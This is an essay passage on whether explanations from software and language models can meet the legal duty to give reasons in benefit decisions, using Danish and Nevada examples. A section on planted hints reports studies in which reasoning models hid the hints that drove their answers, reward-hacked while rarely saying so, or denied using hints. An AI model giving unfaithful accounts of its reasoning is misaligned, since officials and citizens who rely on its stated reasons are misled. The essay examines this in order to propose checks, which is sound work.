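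The paper concludes that explanations for end users serve only the last function well, and that this is dangerous because explanations can make people accept a system without helping them examine it. It cites an experiment in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification. It also cites a 2017 survey of several hundred papers. The survey found growing interest in explanations that persuade users or raise their trust, while work on showing how systems operate had levelled off or declined.

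The conclusion is too broad where an authority remains responsible for the software. If the municipality had to defend the weight of 0.08 in public, its officials might look for better features. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues acknowledge that explanations might affect the people who design and use a model, but think the effect is probably small and needs more study. They also describe the output of explanation methods as a clue that an expert must follow up, which makes it a poor basis for an appeal. That is often true for complex models, but a parent can spot a wrong number of hospital nights without an expert.

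### When the code follows the statute

Software that people write to apply a legal rule poses the hardest problem for the argument. Section 87 covers children under 18, and a program could check that condition directly. Its trace might read:

> Date of birth: 3 March 2008. Date of claim: 10 April 2026. Age: 18. Section 87 covers children under 18. Result: refusal.

If the municipality printed this on its letterhead, it would probably be an adequate statement of reasons. It is also an accurate account of what the program did. So at least some causal accounts seem to show that a decision follows from the facts under the law.

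A faithful trace can show that a program followed its rule, but not that the rule states the law correctly. Software in Colorado unlawfully denied food stamps to people with drug convictions, and its trace would have had the same form as one from software that applied the law correctly. The justification for a decision depends on how accurately the statute was translated into code and on whether anyone can defend that translation.

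Even simple rules need interpretation. If a child turns 18 in the middle of a month, the program could stop the payment on the birthday, at the end of the month, or on some other date. The trace records which option the programmer chose, but not the legal argument needed to justify it.

Defenders of coded rules could answer that a caseworker's letter has the same gap. A letter that cites section 87 does not prove that the section is valid, or that the appeals board has interpreted it correctly. Every statement of reasons relies on earlier legal work. This answer is partly right. When a program applies a correct legal rule and its trace shows that rule, the authority can adopt the trace as its reasons. The trace then counts as reasons because the authority is willing to stand behind the rule as law. If the parent disputes the rule, the municipality cannot reply merely that the program ran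 as designed.

A trained model usually has no such legal work behind it. In Columbia Law Review's 2019 symposium issue, *Common Law for the Age of AI*, Katherine Strandburg compares developing the criteria for an automated tool with making rules. Officials who write a rule can discuss how it will apply to unusual people. An epilepsy specialist who read a draft rule about hospital nights, for example, would probably have objected at once. If nobody can understand a tool's criteria, it is harder to tell whether they will work in such cases, and harder for data scientists and subject experts to talk to each other.

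Language models complicate this distinction because they can write the legal argument themselves. *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), a post on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, notes that generative AI may reliably produce reasons for recommendations that overworked officials then rubber-stamp. Górski is working on such a system for credit decisions. It would give a language model the facts of the case and the results of technical explanation methods, and use rules written by experts to guard against invented claims. A letter from such a system might set out the facts and the law well, but it would be another output of the software, not an account of how the software reached the decision.

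### Proving that a forbidden factor counted

Explainability is much more useful as evidence against a decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe testing a loan decision by changing only the applicant's race and running the system again. If the result changes and race played an inappropriate role, they call that a "legally sufficient explanation". The court does not need to know how the software works, and the company can keep its trade secrets.

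Suppose that a municipality's neural network gives a family a probability of 0.46, below the threshold of 0.5, but gives 0.53 when an auditor changes only the parent's country of birth. The municipality might be able to write a respectable letter about the child's illness, but the parent's origin, an apparently forbidden factor, would still have decided the claim. The same test can reveal an irrelevant factor, such as the day of the week on which the family applied.

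An account of causes can therefore help to prove that a decision was unlawful, but it cannot prove that a decision was lawful. The benefit model's refusal of the boy with epilepsy is wrong even though the model doesn't use his race, his sex or his parents' origin. And whenever the test shows that a factor changed the result, lawyers still have to turn to the law to determine whether that factor was allowed to count.

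Doshi-Velez and colleagues add that if a system reconstructs race from other data, such as shopping patterns, the auditor has no race field to change. To check for such proxies, someone has to collect the protected information, which the paper says the law should allow only for testing. Even with that information, some tests are hard to construct. To check whether a system that reads faces discriminates by gender, an auditor would need two faces that differ only in gender.

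These tests also require records detailed enough to rerun the decision. A doctor can often explain a diagnosis years later from memory and notes, but a software system may have no record of how it reached a decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that courts can deal with missing evidence, for example by drawing conclusions against the side that could have provided it.

Ashley Deeks, also writing in the Columbia Law Review, argues that judges should take the lead in demanding explanations of algorithmic results and work out case by case what form these should take. That approach fits the evidence well because different disputes call for different tests. A judge in a discrimination case might want to see what the result would be if only the applicant's race were changed, while a judge who suspects a data error would want to see the inputs and their sources.

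### From many families to one

A statistical model's score also doesn't show whether an individual claim resembles the past claims that were granted or those that were refused. A score of 0.31 for a new family means only that caseworkers granted about 31 of every 100 past claims with figures like these. Even if every one of those decisions was correct, refusing all 100 claims would be wrong about 31 times.

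A child also belongs to many groups. Suppose caseworkers had granted 80 of every 100 claims for children with epilepsy. The prediction for the boy would then be refusal if based on his hospital nights, but approval if based on his diagnosis. Adding more features would make the group smaller and might improve the prediction. But unless those features capture how the illness affects daily life, the group will still include both children who meet the legal test and children who don't.

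Danish practice already treats a general risk as insufficient, as Ankestyrelsen's ruling on the premature baby shows. It would be odd to reject the mother's statistic about a group in that case and then let a municipality refuse the boy based on another such statistic.

All prediction relies on groups. The doctor who expected a child's anxiety to last six to twelve months was presumably drawing on experience with other children. But the doctor was predicting how long the anxiety would last, which is legally relevant, and the parents can challenge that forecast with facts about their own child. The 0.31 is about past caseworkers. A model that predicted how long illnesses last would be much closer to the doctor, and a municipality could reasonably cite its forecast as evidence, provided that somebody then considered what was different about the child.

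The Supreme Court of Wisconsin adopted a similar compromise in 2016. Eric Loomis had received a six-year prison sentence after the judge saw a COMPAS report on his risk of reoffending. The program's maker kept the formula secret. The court allowed judges to consult the scores but warned that the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals. Judges must therefore be able to support the sentence with other factors. Górski cites the case as an example of a court accepting an unexplained algorithm because the decision had a separate rationale.

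Group statistics are better suited to judging a system as a whole. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that some subtle forms of discrimination may appear only across many decisions. In American cases about employment, housing and jury selection, such a pattern can be enough to require the decision-maker to explain its decisions. But Doshi-Velez and colleagues add that these figures cannot establish who is to blame in a particular decision. A finding that the tool refuses too many children with epilepsy would give the boy's parents a strong reason to demand a new assessment, but it would not prove that he qualifies.

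### Whether the decision or the system needs explaining

Robbins (2019) argues in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* that the need for an explanation comes from the decision and the harm it can do. Much of this debate, including organisations' calls for explainable AI, therefore wrongly focuses on the technology. A municipality might use one neural network to forecast how many claims will arrive next winter and another to refuse them. It owes nobody reasons for the forecast, but it does owe reasons for a refusal, whether a network, a formula or a caseworker produced it.

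This fits the duty to give reasons well, since the law attaches that duty to decisions. Robbins then draws the stronger conclusion that decisions requiring an explanation should never come from a machine-learning model. He argues that people can use an explanation to check a decision only if they already know which considerations are acceptable. If they can list these, they can write them into an ordinary program and do not need machine learning.

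A list of legal conditions is not enough to write a program. The conditions in section 87 are enough for a person to recognise hospital nights as a poor substitute, but a programmer who turned them into a formula would have to invent thresholds that the law does not contain. People can also recognise an unacceptable consideration, such as skin colour, without a complete list of acceptable ones.

Robbins's argument is stronger when a refusal rests only on a model's output. Neither the output nor an account of the model contains the legal reasons, so they have to come from somewhere else. One solution is to ban the model. Another is to let the software sort the claims and have a caseworker decide each one under section 87. That works only if the caseworker really decides, rather than finding legal wording for a refusal the software has already made.

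## Whether reasons can be trusted without explainability

Explaining the software is not enough to fulfil a duty to give reasons, and it may not be necessary either. Danish caseworkers refused benefits for decades without anyone requesting an explanation of what happened in their brains. If the municipality's letter states the facts and applies section 87 correctly, and the parent can appeal, it isn't obvious why anyone should also need to know what happened inside a computer.

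Olsen, Slosser and Hildebrandt, who used the Danish benefit to distinguish causal from legal explanation, take roughly this view. An authority need not describe a caseworker's neurons, education or life story, although all of these influenced the decision, and in their view it need not describe a model's weights either. Citizens are protected because they can challenge the decision on its legal basis. Using the same standard for human and automated decisions also leaves the authority fully responsible for them, whatever tools it used. They still consider transparent software desirable, but mainly because it helps people trust the technology.

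### How well people know their own reasons

Psychologists have long doubted that people can accurately report why they did something. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and 12 per cent chose the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked.

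In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Most participants did not notice the switch, and explained in good faith why they had preferred a face they had rejected.

John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) use evidence of this kind to argue against stricter rules for machines than for people. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, they say that critics hold software to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because those critics overestimate how transparent people are. Judges give reasons, but nobody can inspect how a trial judge decided whether a witness was believable, and appeal courts seldom overturn that finding.

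Zerilli and colleagues also argue that describing a system's internal workings is the wrong kind of explanation. They borrow from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explaining a thing by its physics, by its design, and by beliefs and desires. Mary's wish to save for a house explains why she stays home on Saturday better than a description of her brain would. They think explanations of software decisions should likewise give reasons, for example by listing which factors counted for and against a driver who wants cheap insurance. In their view, how much transparency the law should require depends on the stakes, not on whether a person or a machine decides.

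One objection is that a single program can decide millions of cases. The reply is that a supreme court's ruling also binds everyone in the country. Still, if software became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, stricter rules might be justified to get the best out of it.

The psychological research shows that an honest official can give a false reason. It is less clear how often this happens when a caseworker applies written criteria to a file, which is quite different from choosing stockings. Courts also sometimes look behind an official's reasons. In *Baker*, the immigration officer's notes revealed an apparent bias that the refusal letter did not, and Baker's lawyer could find it without knowing how the officer's brain worked. So the comparison with people supports asking what the equivalent of those notes would be for software, rather than asking for nothing.

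### Choosing blind between two drafts

Olsen, Slosser and Hildebrandt propose a practical way to hold software to the human standard, which they call an "administrative Turing test". In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that a machine could be said to think if a judge who exchanged written messages with it and with a person could not tell which was which. The administrative version, set out again in Verfassungsblog's *Thoughts on the Black Box* (2022), works as follows:

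1. A caseworker and a program each draft a decision on the same claim.
2. A senior official receives both drafts without knowing who or what wrote them.
3. The official finalises the decision, starting from whichever draft is more convincing and explains the outcome better to the citizen.
4. The final decision joins the data from which the program learns.

The last step is meant to keep the program up to date. A program trained only once would keep applying old practice, for instance after doctors had begun to diagnose a condition differently. A program that learned from its own unedited drafts would mostly repeat itself. The three also describe a cheaper arrangement, in which the authority randomly sends some claims to the program and the rest to caseworkers, and a senior official signs everything.

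The blind comparison has an advantage over asking an official to approve a machine's draft, because when the two drafts reach opposite results, the official has to work out which is right and cannot defer to the computer. But someone must still write a human draft for every claim tested, so most of the savings disappear unless the authority tests only a sample.

The weakness is that the official picks the more convincing draft, which may be untrue. Danish law requires the stated reasons to be truthful, as Olsen, Slosser and Hildebrandt themselves point out. Suppose that a program refuses the boy with epilepsy because he has spent few nights in hospital, but then writes a fluent paragraph saying that his school assistant keeps the effects on his daily life small. A caseworker's draft might reach the same result in clumsier words. The official would probably choose the program's version, and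 nothing in the procedure would reveal that the program had reached its result for a different reason.

A defender could reply that the decision is the official's, not the program's. If the official read the file and was persuaded by the point about the assistant, the letter truthfully states why the municipality refused. I find no fault in that reply, provided the official weighed the evidence and did not just compare two pieces of prose.

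The proposal also depends on the quality of existing letters. The three describe a typical refusal as boilerplate that cites the rules and says the information did not meet the criteria "or some similarly vague language". Ankestyrelsen would reject such a letter as inadequate. It also found legal flaws in many of the human decisions it reviewed, so a draft that an official cannot tell from a caseworker's may be no better. In their Verfassungsblog post, the three concede that their approach could lock in authorities' reluctance to go into detail. They also limit it to a small set of decisions, made on paper in areas with many similar past cases, and accept that citizens may distrust a machine's letter even if a human could have written the same words.

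### Whether a reason binds whoever gives it

The philosopher Uwe Peters rejects the claim that people and machines are equally opaque. He argues that when people state a reason, they commit themselves to it as well as reporting on their minds, and they tend to act consistently with it afterward. A recruiter who says she rejected someone for lack of experience will face criticism if she hires an equally inexperienced person the next day. Her stated reason therefore helps others predict what she will do, even if it was not quite why she rejected the first candidate.

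Peters finds support in experiments that seem to reflect badly on human decision-makers. People who had been tricked into defending a face they had not picked tended to choose that face when researchers later showed them the same pair. In a related study, researchers misled participants about how they had rated a political statement. Many then argued for the opposite of their real answer, and some still held the new view a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it.

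Explanation software such as LIME does not make the model it describes conform to the explanation. Peters imagines a program that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, while the explanation software attributes its predictions to age because the two are correlated in the data. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer corrects it. Worse, people may trust it more than they should, since they are used to hearing reasons from speakers who try to live up to them.

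This is a good argument about later cases, but it does little for the person in the first one. If a caseworker refuses a family out of dislike and writes that the illness is too mild, the family gains nothing when the caseworker applies that reason consistently to others. The commitment can also come from the municipality instead of the software. The municipality can adopt a reason as its own policy, test whether its program follows it, and change the program if it doesn't. To do that, it needs some way of finding out what the program responds to.

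### Why machines might face a stricter standard

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend the double standard. Their main example is the Boeing 737 Max that crashed in 2018, killing 189 people. Its stability software relied on a single sensor, and when that sensor malfunctioned, the software pushed the nose down. One could explain this in terms of beliefs and desires by saying that the system "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply. That explanation is true in a way, but it omits the fact investigators most needed to know, that one faulty sensor could bring down the aircraft.

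They add that engineers can often inspect and change a program's design, but nobody can redesign a caseworker's brain. People are therefore more responsible for what their software does and should examine it more closely. Even Zerilli and colleagues agree that a decision system should be as transparent as feasible if the burden is small. If software can be made more transparent than a person with reasonable effort, that principle already produces a double standard.

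Another argument is that some models may have no reasons to report. An image classifier might depend on a quantity such as the seventh power of one pixel's value divided by the cube of another's, which corresponds to no ordinary belief. An explanation in everyday terms would then be made up, even if it sounded natural. Recent work on interpretable neurons makes this less likely to be true of a whole network, but it may still be true of any particular output.

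Unlike the crash, a benefits refusal usually doesn't involve a malfunction. But the municipality's treatment of a blank hospital field as zero is a similar design fault, and a letter giving only legal reasons would hide it.

### Machine-written reasons in Nevada

When Zerilli and colleagues wrote in 2019, software could produce a score or a list of factors, but a person had to write the legal reasons. Language models now write legal reasons too. Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation has bought a Google system that drafts rulings on unemployment benefit appeals.

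Under the old procedure, a state employee called a referee held a hearing and then wrote a decision. The referee still holds the hearing. The system then reviews the transcript and documents, checks the relevant law and drafts a ruling, which the referee must approve, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The state uses an existing model and did not train a new one. Gizmodo reports that the system looks up passages in a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals, and the model uses them to write its answer.

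State officials approved the contract in August 2024. It required a 90 per cent success rate, measured by whether state workers judged the system's decisions correct. Reaching that level took longer than planned. In tests on old appeals, the system sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or failed to use all the documents, but the department's director says these faults have been fixed. The project costs $2.6 million. The department was rolling the tool out in March 2026, according to *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (Arab Times, 2026), a reprinted Associated Press story. *Wrong answers, faster*, a later opinion piece by the consultant Bryan Driscoll in The Nevada Independent, describes the roll-out as complete.

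The department says the system can produce a ruling in 5 minutes, while a referee needs between 10 minutes and several hours. Review adds 10 to 30 minutes. A simple appeal could therefore take longer than before, and a complicated one much less time. Most of the saving comes from the hours a referee used to spend going through the evidence and writing the reasons.

In a project description published by NASCIO (2025), an association of state technology chiefs, Nevada says the tool is meant to "augment and amplify" referees' skills, not replace them. Driscoll doubts this will last. People tend to defer to a machine's recommendation even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it, and a referee who often rejects drafts will slow a process designed for speed.

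Nevada had more than 10,000 appeals outstanding in the summer of 2024. If the system drafted that many rulings and only just met the 90 per cent requirement, about 1,000 would be wrong, and referees would have to catch them. The requirement concerns whether the decision was correct, so a draft could count as a success even if its stated reasons had nothing to do with how the model arrived at the result.

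Mistakes in a referee's decision may be hard to undo. Frank Pasquale, writing on AUSPUBLAW, reports experts' warning that a Nevada district court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's. If a referee signs a mistaken finding about whether a worker resigned or was dismissed, the court might have to accept it as though the referee had weighed the testimony.

### Whether an official can delegate the thinking

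Pasquale's own objection, made in November 2025, would apply even if the drafts were accurate. He argues that decision-makers often have a duty to think about the case themselves and cannot delegate it to a machine. His main authority is *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a proposed bridge to Hindmarsh Island. Aboriginal women had objected to the development for reasons they did not want to disclose publicly. The law required the minister to consider the representations people had made, but he relied on a summary. The court held that staff could help him find out what the material contained, but he had to know what people had said and evaluate it himself.

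A later Australian case, *Carrascalao* (2017), shows how a court can enforce such a duty. A minister had cancelled two men's visas on the basis of more than 700 pages of material. The court found that he had spent at most 43 minutes on both cases, which was not enough to consider them properly. The timings were sufficient evidence, so the court did not need to know what he was thinking.

Pasquale accepts that some matters are too simple or minor for this, such as a traffic ticket backed by video or a fishing licence application. For other decisions, he rejects the comparison between a language model and a human clerk who drafts for a judge. He argues partly that a model merely predicts the next token and has no experience of the hardship a refusal can cause. That doesn't show that its legal analysis is poor, and a clerk may have no experience of unemployment either. His stronger argument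 is that if the law requires the official to consider the case, it doesn't matter how good the clerk is.

How far this applies depends on the statute. *Tickner* concerned a minister with a personal duty to consider particular documents. American law puts more weight on explanation, and Pasquale's suggestion that the word "articulate" in *State Farm* implies thought is a weak basis for a similar duty in the United States. A Nevada referee has heard the witnesses, which the Australian minister had not. But a referee who listens to a hearing and then signs whatever the system drafts may not have decided anything.

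Personal consideration can also fail if the official doesn't get the information they need from the software. Cofone's *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning* describes how the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag possible fraud in childcare benefit claims. The algorithm gave higher risk scores to families with certain characteristics, including dual nationality. Civil servants reviewed the flagged claims, but nobody told them the reasons for the flags. The authority wrongly accused more than 26,000 families. Reviewers who saw only a high score might reasonably have assumed that the system had found something suspicious, but they could have disregarded dual nationality if they had known it had raised the score.

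### Planted hints

The reasons in a language model's draft may not reflect what drove the result. Researchers have tested this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint almost certainly caused the change, and an accurate account of the model's reasoning should mention it.

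Anthropic ran such tests in 2025 on two *reasoning models*, which write out their working before they answer. It used six kinds of hint, including some that suggested the model had obtained the answer improperly. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1. In a second experiment, Anthropic trained models in six settings where exploiting a flaw earned a high score. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in five of the six settings their written reasoning mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time.

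*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which some models did not just omit the hints in a question from their explanations, but wrote that they saw none while demonstrably using them.

Whether a model mentions an influence on its answer may depend on the kind of influence. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 per cent. If something similar happened in benefits decisions, a model might be least likely to mention the facts that helped it match old decisions, such as a parent's country of birth.

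A model can give a false explanation without concealing anything. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had added two numbers by carrying the one, but it had used a different method. Anthropic's researchers suggested that it had learned to explain addition from human-written texts but had developed its own way of adding during training. A model that drafts legal decisions has likewise been trained on many judgments, and could produce the usual explanation for a refusal whatever had led to it.

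These models are now old, and some evidence is more positive. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a counterfactual prediction test, in which a second model predicts the first one's answer to an altered case, such as a heart patient with slightly different symptoms. The explanations were informative for every model in the study. They also seemed to reveal things that an outside observer could not have worked out.

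Both findings can be true. An explanation that correctly names the symptoms will usually help with prediction, even if it omits something that matters only occasionally. But when a family is refused, the omitted factor may be what made the decision unlawful.

### Changing the file and running it again

Planted hints are artificial, because the researchers know in advance what to look for. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied unexpected behaviour on ordinary prompts. Their pipeline runs a model 30 times on each prompt, and an AI investigator flags an odd behaviour in the responses. The investigator then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

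In one case, Google's Gemma 3 had to explain a short program and misstated the range of its random number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two inputs were called "max" and "min", although they did not work as a maximum and a minimum. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had evidently caused the error.

The team then tested whether tools that read a model's internal activity would help to predict the results of such experiments. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, was shown a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour, with and without each of three tools. None of the tools, one of which was based on sparse autoencoders, improved its predictions. One tool's descriptions contained an explicit causal claim in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where the edit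 changed the behaviour. In earlier studies, the same kinds of tool had helped to find behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

Internal methods may still be useful, because the team only allowed tools that read the network. It excluded methods that switch parts of the network off, since these come close to running the experiment itself. But the result suggests that an authority wanting to know why a model recommended a refusal should first edit the file and run the model again. An investigation costs about one or two dollars, and less with cheaper models. Long hearing transcripts would cost more, though probably still little compared with a referee's time.

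The results are also a reason for caution about hint tests. Karvonen and colleagues cite an earlier training method that improved results by 35 percentage points on planted hints but by only 2 points on more general questions. They trained models to predict how edits would change the models' behaviour, and this training carried over to new settings much better. Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words had mixed results.

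### Using explainability to check the stated reasons

Explainability might therefore be unnecessary for writing reasons but useful for checking whether the stated reasons actually produced the decision. The duty to give reasons requires that they did. The rule against reasons thought up after a challenge does not ensure this, because a language model can compose a plausible reason seconds after reaching a result, before the decision letter is sent.

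Suppose that a municipality's language model drafts a refusal for the boy with epilepsy. The draft says that his seizures do not have grave effects on his daily life because he has an assistant at school. An auditor runs the model 30 times on each of three versions of the file, with these invented results:

| Version of the file | Refusals in 30 runs |
|---|---|
| Original, with 5 hospital nights and an assistant | 27 |
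| No assistant, and several seizures a day | 26 |
| Original, but with 15 hospital nights | 3 |

Making the boy's daily life much harder changed the number of refusals by only one, which could easily be chance. Adding ten nights in hospital reversed most of the refusals. The reason stated in the draft therefore did not drive the result, but a senior official reading the draft would have had no way to tell.

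As with the test for forbidden factors, an auditor can rerun a case with one fact changed without understanding the model's weights, provided that the supplier still gives access to the same version of the model. The check has no close equivalent for people, because nobody can make a caseworker forget a claim before deciding it again. Günther and Kasirzadeh's argument is strongest here, since the stricter standard for software is both feasible and inexpensive.

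The need for the check depends on how much the software influenced the decision. If a caseworker studies the file and writes down a conclusion before opening the model's draft, the reasons cannot have come from the model. The model's explainability then matters little for that letter, unless the model chose which claims to examine. If the caseworker starts from the draft, its hidden grounds can become the municipality's, as happened with the Dutch reviewers who saw only a risk score.

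Some results will be ambiguous. A letter might refuse a claim both because the illness is mild and because the child does not need care at home. Changing only one of these facts would leave the refusal in place, even if the model relied on both, so the auditor would have to change them together. Edits can also produce an implausible file, such as one in which a child has several seizures a day but the school reports no concerns. The model may then be responding to the contradiction rather than to the edited fact.

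A reason can also pass the check and be legally wrong. If the draft had said that the municipality was refusing because the boy had spent only five nights in hospital, the auditor would have found it truthful, but Ankestyrelsen would still have had to overturn the refusal.
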